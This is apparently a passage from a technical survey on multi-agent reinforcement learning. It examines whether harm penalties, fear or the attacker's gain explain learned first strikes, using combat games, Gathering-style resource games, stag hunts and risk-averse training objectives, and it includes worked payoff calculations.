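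A policy that researchers call "conservative" may not have a heavier penalty for damage to itself. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2023) describes an agent for simulated dogfights between F-16s, in a competition run by the US military's research agency. The agent switched between several separately trained policies, including an "aggressive shooter" and a "conservative shooter". Both of these weighted hits taken about as much as hits given.

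The two shooters differed in how their weights changed with distance. The conservative shooter had a weight of 3 on both hits taken and hits given at every range. For the aggressive shooter, the weight on hits taken rose from 2 at 4,100 feet to 4 at 400 feet, and the weight on hits given rose in much the same way. The aggressive shooter therefore had the larger penalty for being hit inside about 2,250 feet.

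It avoided enemy fire more at close range than at long range, as its penalty would suggest. But it also took close shots that could leave it exposed, because those shots also earned more reward. The conservative shooter evaded fire equally at all ranges, which made it the stronger evader overall. The comparison is evidence that agents respond to where a penalty applies, but it does not test a larger penalty.

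### Penalties for harm from a teammate

In one experiment, Selmonaj and colleagues raised the penalty for being shot down by a teammate. Under their standard reward for fighting, an aircraft that shot down a teammate lost 2 points, while the victim lost only the chance to earn more. The experiment took 2 points from the victim too. Any aircraft could be a victim, so the change raised the harm penalty for all of them.

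In two-against-two fights, friendly-fire incidents fell and draws rose noticeably. Aircraft shot down slightly fewer enemies and suffered slightly fewer losses. The researchers attribute this to greater caution, and they kept the standard reward because aircraft trained with it won more fights.

An aircraft could in principle have escaped the new penalty by shooting its teammate first, but it would have lost 2 points and a useful partner. It would have given up much less by staying out of the teammate's line of fire, so the three-action comparison predicts caution here. However, a teammate's hits are accidental, so this experiment does not show how agents would treat a co-player that might be planning an attack.

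### Two sides that both retreat

If both agents keep away, neither gets hit and neither has any immediate reason to come back. Nair and Karim (2026) encountered a version of this in *LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive NPC Behavior in Multi-Agent Combat Games*, while training a squad of five game characters to fight a single opponent. In some training episodes, the characters received an extra reward for retreating, which was originally large enough to cancel out the reward for staying close to the opponent.

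After about 1.6 million training steps, learning collapsed. The squad was facing an opponent programmed to back away, so both sides retreated and the squad kept collecting reward without fighting, even though winning was worth 5 points to every surviving character. The designers halved the retreat reward and stopped instructing the squad to retreat from opponents that might also retreat.

This episode shows that mutual avoidance can last, but it is weaker evidence about the effects of harm penalties. The squad received reward for distance itself, whereas a harm penalty gives an agent no reason to move farther away once it is out of danger. The squad's opponent also never learned to retreat.

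Rewarding distance can weaken the effect of a harm penalty. Selmonaj and colleagues added 0.1 points per step to the escape reward when enemies were more than 13 kilometres away, and subtracted 0.1 when they were within 6 kilometres. Aircraft trained this way survived for slightly less time than those trained on penalties alone. Twenty steps beyond 13 kilometres earned 2 points, enough to cancel the penalty for being shot down, so an aircraft could be destroyed and still finish with a positive score.

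Agents can also retreat when attacking stops being worthwhile. In *Towards Comprehensive Testing on the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2022) reversed the largest 10% of a StarCraft team's rewards in each episode. The team then tended to lose points for killing enemies and still lost them when its own units died, and the teams fled or quickly died. Tang and colleagues found that two agents in Agar.io, where larger cells swallow smaller ones, ended up hunting apart even without any reward for retreating.

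### Why caution toward enemies is weak evidence

In most of these games the opponent is a known enemy, so q is close to 1 and the agent doesn't need to work out whether an approach is hostile. Setting q to 1 in the three-action comparison gives −L for holding back, −σL for striking and 1 − c − ρL for keeping away. None of these expressions includes what the agent loses by shooting a harmless co-player. The game studies are therefore evidence about whether distance or force protects an agent better, but not about whether the agent would hold back when a co-player might be harmless.

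Keeping away may also lose more reward in games where agents can help each other than in fights, where it gives up a chance to win. An agent that avoids a harmless partner gives up everything the two could have achieved together, which in a stag hunt could be most of the available reward. If keeping away loses as much reward as striking does (c = 1 for the food gatherers), the agent chooses between them only by which leaves less harm.

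Defensive play does not rule out first strikes either. The studies measured match length, draws, goals and survival, but none reports who attacked first. A fighter could stay out of reach for most of a match and still land the first blow when it saw an opening. Some researchers also observe defensive play in agents trained with a risk-averse objective, but they too do not report who attacked first.

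The reward for attacking can also lead an agent to fight when it could escape. Selmonaj and colleagues trained a "commander" that repeatedly told each aircraft either to fight or to use an escape policy it had already learned. The commander received 1 point when an aircraft destroyed an enemy and lost 1 when an enemy destroyed the aircraft. In the versions trained on combat results alone, between 68% and 91% of its commands were to fight. The penalty for being destroyed stayed the same, so the experiment does not show whether a larger one would have changed this.

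### When one agent yields

If one agent learns to keep away, the other learns in an environment where pushing forward is safe. *Deep Learning Agents Trained for Avoidance Behave Like Hawks and Doves* (Reddi and Vinnicombe, 2025) reports this result in a game without weapons. Two agents started on different edges of a 64-by-64 grid and had to reach the opposite sides. Each received a reward for arriving, a small penalty for every step and a large penalty for colliding with the other.

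Although the starting positions were symmetric, one agent learned to go straight to its target while the other learned to give way, stepping aside when the two met head-on and waiting when their paths crossed at right angles. Whichever agent happened to find its reward first became the one that went straight.

Reddi and Vinnicombe explain this with three payoffs. An agent gets the highest, $r_s$, if it goes straight while the other yields. It gets slightly less, $r_a$, if it yields, because it takes longer to arrive. It gets by far the lowest, $r_d$, if both go straight and collide. If the other agent goes straight with probability p, then going straight is better than yielding only when

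$$p < \frac{r_s-r_a}{r_s-r_d}$$

With payoffs of 1 for going straight safely, 0.8 for yielding and −10 for a collision, an agent does better by yielding when the chance that the other goes straight is above 1.8%. If the payoff for a collision is −100 instead, that threshold falls to 0.2%. A larger penalty therefore makes an agent yield at a lower risk of collision. Once one agent yields reliably, the other can go straight without risk, and neither can do better by changing its behaviour alone.

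These payoffs resemble those of Chicken, which biologists call Hawks and Doves. If agents from a large population met at random, both behaviours would earn the same when the share of agents going straight equalled the limit on p, so a larger penalty would make going straight rarer. In a fixed pair, one of the two agents goes straight every time. *Emergent Dominance Hierarchies in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) uses Chicken as its simplest setting for this lopsided relationship, in which two agents tend to settle on the outcome that favours one of them.

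The result shows that a large penalty can lead one agent to keep away and the other to keep going straight, even when both have the same reward function. But going straight is not an attack, and a collision hurts both agents, whereas a shot can hurt only its target.

Avoidance may also encourage attacks, depending on the co-player's payoffs. An agent that always keeps away is no threat, so its co-player has no reason to strike preemptively. If attacking a harmless agent also earns less than leaving it alone (T below R), one agent's avoidance should make the other less likely to attack.

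The incentives change if the avoider leaves something valuable behind. Suppose two food gatherers would normally split a 1-point piece of food, but one of them leaves whenever the other approaches. The other gains an extra half point each time it approaches, and doesn't need to fire unless the avoider stays.

If the avoider stays and nothing happens, its estimate of the value of staying rises, and it may eventually stop leaving. The other agent would protect its extra food by firing a shot that drives the avoider off. An independent learner would not plan to train its co-player this way, but ordinary reinforcement learning can teach it to fire again if the avoider leaves right after being hit, because the shooter collects more food in the same episode.

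## The case that gain, not fear, drives learned aggression

An agent that fires at a timid co-player to drive it off the food gains from the attack, and it would gain just as much if the co-player had no weapon. Gain of this kind may explain much of the aggression in multi-agent experiments. Agents have learned to attack when food was scarce, when attacks freed up land, and when designers rewarded them for attacking. If gain explains most first strikes, the penalty for being harmed matters much less. But in most of these experiments the attackers could also be attacked, so avoiding harm could also have been a reason to strike.

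### Two agents and a patch of apples

The usual evidence that gain drives learned aggression comes from Gathering, an apple game by Leibo and colleagues. Two agents share a grid where apples grow. An agent earns 1 point for each apple it collects, and the apple grows back after a fixed number of steps. Each agent can also fire a beam, and two hits remove the other agent from the game for a fixed number of steps. Neither agent gains or loses points directly from the removal.

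Each agent learned by deep Q-learning, in which a neural network produces the estimates Q(o, a). The agent saw 15 squares ahead and 10 to either side, and it could step in four directions, turn left or right, fire, or stand still. It acted at random at first, and 10% of the time by the end of training. Training lasted 40 million steps, in episodes of 1,000.

Leibo and colleagues repeated the training, varying how quickly apples grew back and how long a hit removed an agent. They measured aggression as the number of shots per unit of time that both agents were in play. Agents fired more often when apples grew back slowly or when hits removed a rival for a long time. These differences appeared early in training and mostly lasted. Where the firing rate changed later, it almost always rose.

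*Understanding Agent Cooperation* (Leibo, Lanctot and colleagues, 2017), a summary for general readers, explains the effect of scarcity by what the attacker gains, which is time alone with the few apples.

The measure counts every shot, so two agents that keep taking turns removing each other get a high score, even if only one of them ever attacked first.

### A longer removal changes two things

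The effect of removal time is consistent with both gain and fear. A longer removal gives the attacker more time alone with the apples, but it also means a larger loss for the victim. An agent that learned to fire more often under long removals could have done so because firing won it more apples or because it prevented that larger loss.

A simple model shows why the experiment cannot separate the two. Suppose an agent can pick at most one apple every two steps, and two agents in play share whatever grows equally. The last two columns give the effect of each step that one agent spends out of the game:

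| Apples grown per step | Each agent's income when sharing | Income when alone | Attacker's gain | Victim's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.75 | 0.375 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.375 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.125 |

The attacker's gain and the victim's loss both increase in proportion to removal time. When half an apple grows per step, the attacker gains 6.25 points from a 25-step removal and the victim loses 6.25. A 100-step removal raises both figures to 25. An explicit fine on the victim, like the 50 points in Clean Up, would raise only the loss.

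The effect of scarcity is more informative. As growth falls from 1 apple per step to 0.5, the attacker's gain rises from nothing to 0.25 per step, while the victim's loss halves. Agents fired most when apples were scarce. If they fired mainly to avoid loss, they should have fired most when apples were plentiful, because that is when an agent loses the most by being removed.

This argument has two weaknesses. First, when apples are scarce, an agent waiting for them to grow back gives up nothing by firing, so even a slight fear could be enough to make it fire. Second, fear requires a co-player that might attack. When apples were plentiful, neither agent had any reason to start shooting, so each learned beside a mostly harmless co-player. The fear explanation would also predict restraint in agents that rarely come under attack.

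### Payoffs from trained agents

Leibo and colleagues did consider fear. To find out which of the classic two-player games Gathering resembled, they estimated R, T, P and S by pairing trained agents. They took "cooperative" policies from agents trained with plentiful apples and short removals, and "defecting" policies from agents trained with scarce apples and long removals. They picked policies from each group, matched them against one another for an episode, and recorded what each agent earned, repeating this until the averages settled. They did the same for each combination of regrowth and removal times. They call the result an empirical payoff matrix because the payoffs come from play instead of from the rules.

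Some combinations produced no social dilemma. Most of the others were Prisoner's Dilemmas, which involve both fear and greed. Leibo and colleagues interpret greed as the temptation to remove a rival and take all the apples, and fear as the danger of being removed by an aggressive rival.

However, they explain that P is higher than S because two aggressive agents tend to take turns removing each other, so each gets some time alone with the apples. A peaceful agent facing an aggressive one never fires, so it never gets that time. Part of what an agent gains by fighting back is therefore the extra food it collects while its rival is away, and a positive P − S in Gathering does not show that agents attacked to protect themselves. The same problem arises in Long's Civilization Game, where the bonus for invading accounted for all of the fear.

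The peaceful policies were also trained in an environment where firing brought little benefit, so they may have done badly against an aggressive agent partly because they had never learned to dodge. A peaceful agent that was good at dodging would have a higher S, which would reduce the measured fear.

Leibo and colleagues found a wider variety of payoff matrices in a second game, Wolfpack, where two wolves hunt one prey and earn more if both are nearby when one of them catches it. Some of these matrices were Stag Hunts, which have fear without greed. But defecting in Wolfpack means hunting alone, not attacking the other wolf.

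Tests with more than two agents have the same limitation. *SocialJax* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) uses Schelling diagrams to check games for fear and greed. These diagrams plot the average payoffs of cooperators and defectors against the number of co-players who cooperate. In Clean Up, an agent can defect just by leaving the river dirty. A game can therefore contain fear in the technical sense without giving anyone a reason to strike first.

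### Patience, stored experience and network size

Leibo and colleagues also kept the rules of Gathering fixed and changed the agents. Agents that gave more weight to future reward fired more. Their explanation is that firing benefits the attacker only later, when it collects apples while its rival is gone.

The same result would be expected if fear drove the attacks, because the victim's losses also lie in the future and so matter more to a more patient agent. In the model above, with half an apple growing per step and a removal of 25 steps, the attacker's discounted gain is about 5.6 points at γ = 0.99 and 2.3 points at γ = 0.9. The victim's discounted loss equals the attacker's gain at each value of γ.

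Even the patient agents did not learn to attack when apples were very plentiful, which does favour gain as the explanation. Apples grew back faster than one agent could collect them, so an agent would have gained nothing by removing its rival. A patient agent would still have lost a lot if its rival had removed it, but again it had little reason to expect an attack.

Agents that stored more experience fired less. Each agent learned from a store of its most recent steps, 100,000 by default and a million in the larger version. Leibo and colleagues suggest that a larger store gave the agent more experience of its rival, which improved its evasion more than its aim. If so, attacks succeeded less often, and the agents learned to make fewer of them. But a larger store also keeps older data about a rival that has since changed, so the agents may simply have adapted more slowly.

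Leibo and colleagues found that agents with larger neural networks fired more at every level of scarcity they compared. They attribute this to the difficulty of attacking. An agent can collect apples while almost ignoring its rival, but to hit a moving rival it has to track it and line up the shot, which a small network may not manage. Since a preemptive strike requires the same skill as a greedy one, we can infer little about motive from network size. However, a peaceful result from a small network may not hold for a larger one.

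### An attacker with nothing to fear

A cleaner test would arm only one agent, so that fear of being attacked could not explain any attacks it learned. Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017) ran such an experiment in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, although they were interested in territory, not fear.

Their game resembles Gathering, but apples grow back faster when more apples are nearby, and never grow back in an area that agents have stripped bare. One hit removes an agent for 25 steps. As in Gathering, a hit does not directly change the score of the shooter or the target.

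When every agent had a beam, training went through three phases. For about the first 900 episodes, the agents found no benefit in firing and quickly learned to stop. They then became so good at harvesting that they stripped the map, and at the worst point they collected less than half as many apples as they had when acting at random. From about episode 1,500, they fired steadily more often, having learned that removing another agent when apples were very scarce left more for themselves. The apples then recovered because fewer agents were harvesting at any one time.

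The first phase of training is mild evidence against the fear explanation. The agents began by acting at random, including firing, so each was in real danger of being hit. An agent collecting an apple every other step would lose about 11 discounted points each time it was hit. Yet the agents learned to stop firing rather than to fire first. But with so many agents shooting, σ was close to 1, so a preemptive strike would have achieved little.

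The third phase is harder to interpret. At first, agents fired only when apples were scarce, but as training continued they fired at higher and higher levels of abundance. Perhaps they had learned to defend a growing stock of food. Or they may have started fighting for gain and then fought in more situations out of fear, because the other agents were now likely to shoot. Perolat and colleagues did not test this.

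In the one-sided experiment, only one of twelve agents could fire. It learned to hold a territory by shooting at agents that came near, and it earned more than the other eleven while moving over a smaller part of the map. Inside its territory it harvested sustainably, since the other agents couldn't take the apples it left to grow.

This agent had no attack to preempt, so gain was enough to produce its first strikes. Fear could still add to aggression when every agent is armed. Measuring its effect would require comparing how often this agent fires when the other eleven can shoot back with how often it fires when they can't.

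### Crowding and a bonus for attack

Competition for food also leads to violence in larger groups. The simulation platform *MAgent* (2017) includes another game called Gathering, in which agents can eat food or kill other agents to keep it for themselves. After training, the agents rushed to the food, but when two came close, they tried to kill each other. Agents near the same food are also near enough to attack each other, so gain and danger occur together here too.

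Khan, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable Centralized Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Policy Gradients*, adapted this platform for a game they call Survivor. It is useful because it has an explicit penalty for dying. The rewards, as the appendix lists them, are:

| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| Each step | −0.01 |
| Dying | −1 |
| Attacking another agent alone | −0.1 |
| Attacking another agent as part of a group | +1 |
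| Eating a piece of food | +5 |

Each game lasted 200 steps and had 160 pieces of food in the middle of the map. When there were 230 agents, they gathered food and left one another alone, and on average 227 survived. When there were 630, those near the food still rushed to eat it, but those near the walls formed groups and attacked others, and on average 490 survived.

The penalty for dying was the same in both versions, so it cannot explain the difference by itself. The crowded version left more agents without food. Even if no agent took more than one piece, at least 470 would get none, compared with at least 70 in the smaller version. An agent with no food in sight could earn little except the bonus for joining an attack.

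That bonus makes Survivor a poor test of whether agents attack to get food. The reward for a single group attack was as large as the penalty for dying, whether or not the attack brought the agent closer to food. The agents furthest from the food were the ones that attacked, but they were rewarded for the attack itself. Crowding also raises the danger by putting more potential attackers within reach.

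The training method is another reason for caution. Khan and colleagues trained a single policy for all the agents to raise their total reward. When two agents attack a third, they gain 2 points between them, and the victim loses 1 if it dies. The total can therefore rise even though the victim's penalty counts fully against the attack. Attackers that learned independently would not count the victim's loss.

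### Learning beside aggressive neighbours

In the Territory games of *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, nine agents compete for reward by colouring parts of the map to claim them. Zapped agents never return, and in the open version all the land they had claimed becomes neutral again, so the same shot removes a rival and frees up its land.

A second version, Territory: Rooms, starts each agent in its own room. Staying there and colouring the walls is an easy policy, but the agents can also break into other rooms, which permanently destroys part of the land. An agent that invades a neighbour leaves its own room undefended, which gives another agent an opportunity to invade. Violence can spread from room to room this way without any agent fearing an attack.

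The designers needed aggressive opponents to test other agents against, so they rewarded some agents for zapping and trained others alongside them under the normal rules. The agents under the normal rules also became fairly aggressive, though they still mainly sought territory. Their reward function was the same as in the ordinary game, and only the agents they trained with were different.

This is the closest the Territory games come to evidence for fear. Waiting is dangerous in a population of zappers, so the agents may have learned to remove their neighbours first. But aggressive neighbours also create opportunities, because when two of them fight, the loser's land is left for someone else to take.

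The test scores suggest that these opportunities were large. Agents trained among themselves with A3C, a common method, scored an average of 236.3 points each. When one of them joined eight of the aggressive agents, it scored only 27.3. But an agent trained with A3C directly against those eight scored 273.4, more than the agents trained among themselves. The designers note that the best policy in this setting is often to wait for a battle, then invade and claim the losing agents' land.

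So in the same aggressive population, an unprepared agent could lose most of its reward while a prepared one ended up better off. An agent that learned to zap there might have done so to avoid the loss or to get the gain. Recording who fired first would help distinguish these explanations, as would a version of the environment in which a removed agent's land became useless to everyone.

### Attacks written by language models

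Language models can also write policies for these games as code, without reinforcement learning. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Gallego (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to write a policy for Gathering and improve it three times. Ten agents then ran the same code on a larger map with about 120 places for apples. Two hits removed an agent for 25 steps, and apples also took 25 steps to grow back.

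Between attempts, each model received either the average reward per agent alone or that reward plus four measures of group outcomes: efficiency, equality, sustainability and peace. In both cases, the model was instructed to maximise reward per agent.

A representative policy from the reward-only condition gave each agent a vertical strip of the map and rules for combat. An agent finished off any opponent directly ahead that had already been hit, chased wounded opponents within 8 squares, and fired a first shot at anyone within 2. It fled if it had been hit and a threat was near. With the extra measures, the representative policy assigned each square to the agent that could reach it soonest, and never fired.

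Neither fear nor gain gave the model a good reason to write the first of these policies, although its first strikes at close range might look like fear of an approaching stranger. All ten agents ran the same code, so one agent could never attack a peaceful one (T) or stay peaceful among attackers (S). The only comparison that mattered was between everyone holding back (R) and everyone fighting (P), and Gallego points out that the combat rules wasted actions that the agents could have used to collect apples.

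The task description may have prompted the rules. Its description of the beam referred to the other agents as "rivals", and the instructions included ready-made functions for finding opponents and aiming at them. One function was named "exploitative_action". A model trained on a lot of game code might add combat because of these cues alone.

The fighting also reduced the number of apples collected only slightly. Policies that Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote from reward alone collected an average of 3.47 apples per step across all ten agents, against 3.53 with the extra measures. The figures for Gemini 3.1 Pro were 4.58 and 4.59. Because the differences in average reward were so small, the models had hardly any reason to remove the combat rules.

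Language models can also control agents directly by choosing each action. In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025), such agents could attack or share while competing for energy, and their behavior varied between models in the same simulation. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, for instance, attacks became rarer as sharing became more common. Evidently, what a language model has learned from text can affect its aggression, along with the payoffs, so it is doubtful that its behavior shows how agents that learn from reward alone would act.

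### When attacking gains nothing

Gathering, Survivor and the Territory games all let an attacker gain something, which limits what they can show about harm penalties. When fear and greed are both positive, as in most of the dilemmas that Leibo and colleagues found, attacking is better whatever the other agent does, so there is no strike threshold for a larger penalty to lower. A larger penalty may increase the advantage of attacking, and so speed up learning, but it doesn't change which policy is better.

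If greed is zero or negative, gain cannot explain an attack. If agents that learn from reward keep attacking in such a game long after they have explored the alternatives, they must be doing so because it protects them. The button experiment, where pressing cost money and earned nothing, is a human example.

An agent that gets no direct reward for attacking may still gain from it. In Perolat and colleagues' study, the armed agent received no reward for hitting anyone, but its long-run return was higher because it had apples to itself.

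In the model above, when an apple grows at every step of Gathering, an agent gains nothing by removing its rival, so it has no greed motive to strike. Suppose that an agent misses 2 points in apples during the four steps it takes to aim and fire, and loses 11 points if it is removed for 25 steps. If a strike always prevents the removal, the strike threshold is 2 / (2 + 11), or about 15%. Adding a 50-point fine for the victim would lower the threshold to about 3%, and a 100-point fine would lower it to just under 2%.

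Two agents in this position have no reason to start a fight, but they may still hit each other by accident. At the end of training under Leibo and colleagues' schedule, about one action in 80 was still a random shot. If these shots led to a removal in 2% of encounters, the agents would do best to hold their fire with a fine of 50 points and to shoot first with a fine of 100, unless keeping away protected them equally well. Neither would be shooting to get more apples, since there would be plenty for both.

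## Whether aversion to risk makes agents attack or hold back

The strike thresholds so far apply to agents that maximise their average return. For such an agent, a 2% chance of losing 20 points counts the same as a certain loss of 0.4. Designers who worry about rare disasters often train agents with a risk-averse objective, which weights bad outcomes more heavily than their probability alone would. A small chance of being attacked can then matter far more to an agent, even if the harm penalty stays the same. Risk aversion may make the agent more or less likely to attack, depending on how badly each of its options can turn out.

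### Counting only the worst outcomes

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average of the worst outcomes, such as the worst tenth. Suppose a food gatherer that holds back has a 98% chance of getting 1 point and a 2% chance of being attacked by its co-player and getting −20. Striking always yields 0, and keeping away always yields 0.5.

Holding back has the highest average:

$$0.98\times 1+0.02\times(-20)=0.58$$

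The worst tenth of its outcomes consists of the 2% that end in an attack and another 8% that end peacefully, and their average is much lower:

$$\frac{0.02\times(-20)+0.08\times 1}{0.10}=-3.2$$

Striking always returns 0 and keeping away always returns 0.5, so the worst tenth of outcomes averages 0 for striking and 0.5 for keeping away. An agent that maximises its average return holds back. An agent that maximises the average of its worst tenth of outcomes keeps away, or strikes if it has nowhere to go.

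In this example CVaR has the same effect as exaggerating the chance of attack. Let w be the share of outcomes that the agent counts. If the chance of attack q is no larger than w, the CVaR of holding back is

$$\left(1-\frac{q}{w}\right)R+\frac{q}{w}S$$

This is the ordinary average with q/w in place of q, so an agent that counts only its worst tenth of outcomes gives a 2% chance of attack the weight that an agent averaging over all outcomes would give a 20% chance. The same substitution works for striking, as long as striking a hostile co-player is no better for the agent than striking a harmless one. The strike threshold then falls from q* to wq*, or from 4.8% to 0.48% in the example.

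If q is larger than w, the agent counts only outcomes that are attacks. It then strikes whenever P is above S, whether a peaceful encounter is worth 1 point or 1,000.

### Weighting bad surprises more than good ones

Expectile training keeps all the outcomes but lets bad surprises change the agent's estimates more than good ones. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Diverse Risk Preferences in Population-based Self-play*, built it into PPO. A surprise δ is the difference between what the agent got, including the estimated value of where it ended up, and what it had expected. Leaving aside details of the step size, the update is

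$$V\leftarrow V+2\eta\left[\tau\max(\delta,0)+(1-\tau)\min(\delta,0)\right]$$

Here V is the estimated value of the agent's situation and τ is a risk level between 0 and 1. Setting τ to 0.5 gives ordinary learning, while lower values make the agent risk-averse and higher values make it risk-seeking. At τ = 0.1, a bad surprise counts nine times as much as a good one of the same size. As τ approaches 0, the estimate approaches the value of the worst possible case.

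The food gatherer's estimated value for holding back converges to the point where the weighted positive and negative prediction errors balance. This is about 0.05 for a mildly risk-averse agent (τ = 0.3) and −2.26 for a strongly risk-averse one (τ = 0.1). Both agents would stay away, which gives a certain reward of 0.5. If they could not leave, the mildly risk-averse agent would narrowly prefer to hold back, while the strongly risk-averse one would strike.

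Jiang and colleagues first tried the method on a single agent in a 4-by-4 grid. The agent received 1 point for reaching a flag and lost 1 point for every step in the water, and half the time a strong wind pushed it in a random direction. It had nobody to attack, so it could be cautious only by keeping away from the water. Agents with τ from 0.2 to 0.4 took the longest path, well away from the water, while those with τ at 0.8 or 0.9 took the shortest, along the water's edge. At τ = 0.1 the agent was so cautious that it sometimes never reached the flag.

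### Risk aversion in the stag hunt

With a second agent, the danger comes from what the other agent does. *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* describes a stag hunt from March 2026 on a 9-by-9 grid. Two agents each pick up a stag or a hare, then meet to receive their payoffs. An agent with a hare gets 2 whatever the other has, while an agent with a stag gets 4 if the other also has a stag and nothing otherwise. Hares are near the agents' starting positions, and stags are in the corners. An episode lasts 75 steps, which allows several meetings.

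The less risk-averse agents learned to hunt stag and reached team returns near 60, while the most risk-averse settled on hare and got about 20. This game is a sensitive test because its four payoffs put the strike threshold at exactly 0.5. On payoffs alone, a risk-neutral agent needs its partner to hunt stag only half the time, and even slight risk aversion raises that requirement.

The agents that hunted hare coped better with erratic partners, which sometimes ignored their training and repeated one action, such as moving in one direction. The most risk-averse agents kept most of their return at every level of disruption, while those that hunted stag lost much of theirs. But the researchers measured each agent against its own undisturbed return, so an agent whose team stays at 20 may still do worse than one whose team falls from 60 to 30.

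The paper is inconsistent about which agents were risk-averse. In its formula, a higher risk parameter makes an agent more cautious, but in its description of the stag hunt, the agents with low values are the cautious ones. The description is more plausible, because a risk-neutral version of the algorithm learned to hunt stag, while the agents with low values hunted hare. If low values had meant almost no risk aversion, those agents should have hunted stag too. The training also used only one random seed, and the algorithm computed both agents' policies together at every step, so the result may not carry over to agents that learn independently.

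The same researchers found that risk aversion did little harm to cooperation in Overcooked, a game in which two agents cook and deliver soup together. With a normal partner, most levels of risk aversion gave similar returns. When the partner malfunctioned 30% of the time, moderately risk-averse agents kept 60–80% of their return, while risk-neutral agents kept less than 40%. Unlike the stag hunt, where an agent can hunt hare alone for a safe payoff, Overcooked has no safe payoff that an agent can collect without its partner.

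Experiments with risk-seeking agents support the same conclusion as the stag hunt. In *Learning Adaptable Risk-Sensitive Policies to Coordinate in Multi-Agent General-Sum Games*, Liu and Fang (2023) used a ten-round stag hunt in which each agent received 2 if both cooperated, −10 if it cooperated alone, and 1 whenever it played safe. Subtracting 1 from every payoff gives the food gatherers' game with a penalty of 11 and a strike that always works, so a risk-neutral agent should play safe if its partner does so more than 8.3% of the time.

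Liu and Fang had each agent estimate the full distribution of its returns, not just the average. During training, they added a bonus to actions with high best-case returns. Pairs trained this way learned to cooperate in every round, which none of the six comparison methods did reliably. One of those six was also risk-seeking, so seeking risk was not enough by itself. The bonus shrank during training, so it mainly affected which of the two stable outcomes the agents reached. An agent that was risk-averse only early in training might likewise reach the worse outcome and stay there after its risk aversion was gone.

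Optimistic agents did badly with a partner that never cooperated. Liu and Fang also trained their agents to predict what the other agent would do, which helped them stop cooperating with such a partner. Without this training, an agent lost 10 points in every round, for a total of −100.

*Optimism as Risk-Seeking in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) explains why caution can hurt agents that share the same reward. Early in training, a partner often does the wrong thing by accident, which makes a good joint plan look bad, and a cautious agent then gives up on the plan. The paper reports that risk-seeking objectives improved coordination on several cooperative tasks. Because every agent in these tasks gets the same reward, none can protect itself at another's expense. The results therefore show that caution can undermine cooperation, but they don't show that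 it leads to attacks.

### How much more trust a cautious agent needs

*The Price of Paranoia* (Ganguly, Jonnalagadda and colleagues, 2026) tries to calculate how far risk aversion raises the trust that cooperation requires. In its stag hunt, each agent gets 5 if both hunt stag, an agent that hunts stag alone gets −5, and an agent that hunts hare gets 2. A risk-neutral agent should hunt stag if the probability that its partner will do so is at least 0.7.

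They model a risk-averse agent as one that subtracts β standard deviations from the average return of hunting stag. Let p be the chance that the partner hunts stag, and let Δ be the gap of 10 points between hunting stag together and alone. The standard deviation is then Δ√(p(1 − p)). The agent is indifferent between stag and hare when

$$-5+p\Delta-\beta\Delta\sqrt{p(1-p)}=2$$

Dividing by Δ and rearranging gives

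$$p-p^*=\beta\sqrt{p(1-p)}$$

For small β, the threshold therefore rises by about β√(p*(1 − p*)). The published formula divides this by Δ once more, which does not follow from the condition. It would also mean that multiplying every payoff by ten made the agent less cautious, although that multiplies averages and standard deviations alike. The difference is large:

| β | Threshold from the published formula | Threshold from the condition itself |
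|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| 0.5 | 0.72 | 0.87 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.94 |

The last column solves the condition exactly, because the approximation for small β gives an impossible probability of 1.16 at β = 1.

The direction of the result therefore holds, and the effect is larger than the published formula implies. The direction also does not depend on measuring risk by standard deviation, which is a crude measure for a payoff with only two possible values. In the same game, an agent that considers only the worst tenth of its outcomes would hunt stag only if its partner did so at least 97% of the time.

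The reason to accept this result is the algebra, because the paper's main experiment cannot confirm it. That experiment tests a "trust factor" that damps the agent's updates, rather than applying risk aversion to returns. In the theory, a positive β means risk aversion, but in this experiment Ganguly and colleagues call the agent with β = 1 risk-seeking and the one with β = −1 risk-averse. An appendix comparison, where risk-averse agents cooperate less under heavy partner noise, uses the theory's meaning again.

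### Sumo wrestlers and volleyball players

In all these stag hunts, the cautious choice was to forage alone. Jiang and colleagues instead used Sumoants, a game in which two simulated four-legged ants try to knock each other over or push each other out of a square ring. They trained agents by self-play, where an agent's opponents are copies of itself, and then matched agents with different risk levels against each other.

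In a bout the paper describes as typical, the more risk-averse agent (τ = 0.3) spread its four legs, lowered its body, gripped the floor and kept as still as possible, while the agent with τ = 0.7 attacked repeatedly. This suggests that risk aversion does not always encourage agents to strike first.

The evidence for the sumo styles is a description and some videos, but the researchers measured a similar difference in a volleyball game. They matched agents with risk levels τ of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 against the risk-neutral agent and averaged the results over 200 matches. Agents with higher risk levels stood farther from the net and hit the ball at a lower angle. The risk-seeking agent tried to spike the ball, while the risk-averse one concentrated on returning it.

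It is not obvious why risk preference should matter in a contest. If a match can only be won or lost, a policy with a better chance of winning also has a better expectile and at least as good an average over its worst tenth of matches. An agent that judged whole matches by either measure would therefore never gain by choosing a policy that won less often. The sumo agents' styles could come from draws, from rewards given during play, or from weighting surprises at every step, which counts against a policy whose prospects swing back and forth. They could also come from chance differences between training runs, since the comparison describes only one pair of agents.

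Self-play may also exaggerate the contrast. A risk-averse ant trains mostly against ants that brace, and a risk-seeking one mostly against ants that attack, so each adapts to a different kind of opponent. Both also face a known enemy, as in most of the combat games discussed earlier.

Even so, bracing is a sensible choice for a cautious ant, because spreading its legs makes it hard to tip over, while lunging can make it lose its footing. The ant also cannot escape danger by leaving the ring, because that loses the bout. Attacking could remove the threat, but a failed attack may leave the ant worse off than waiting.

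### When the safest choice is an attack

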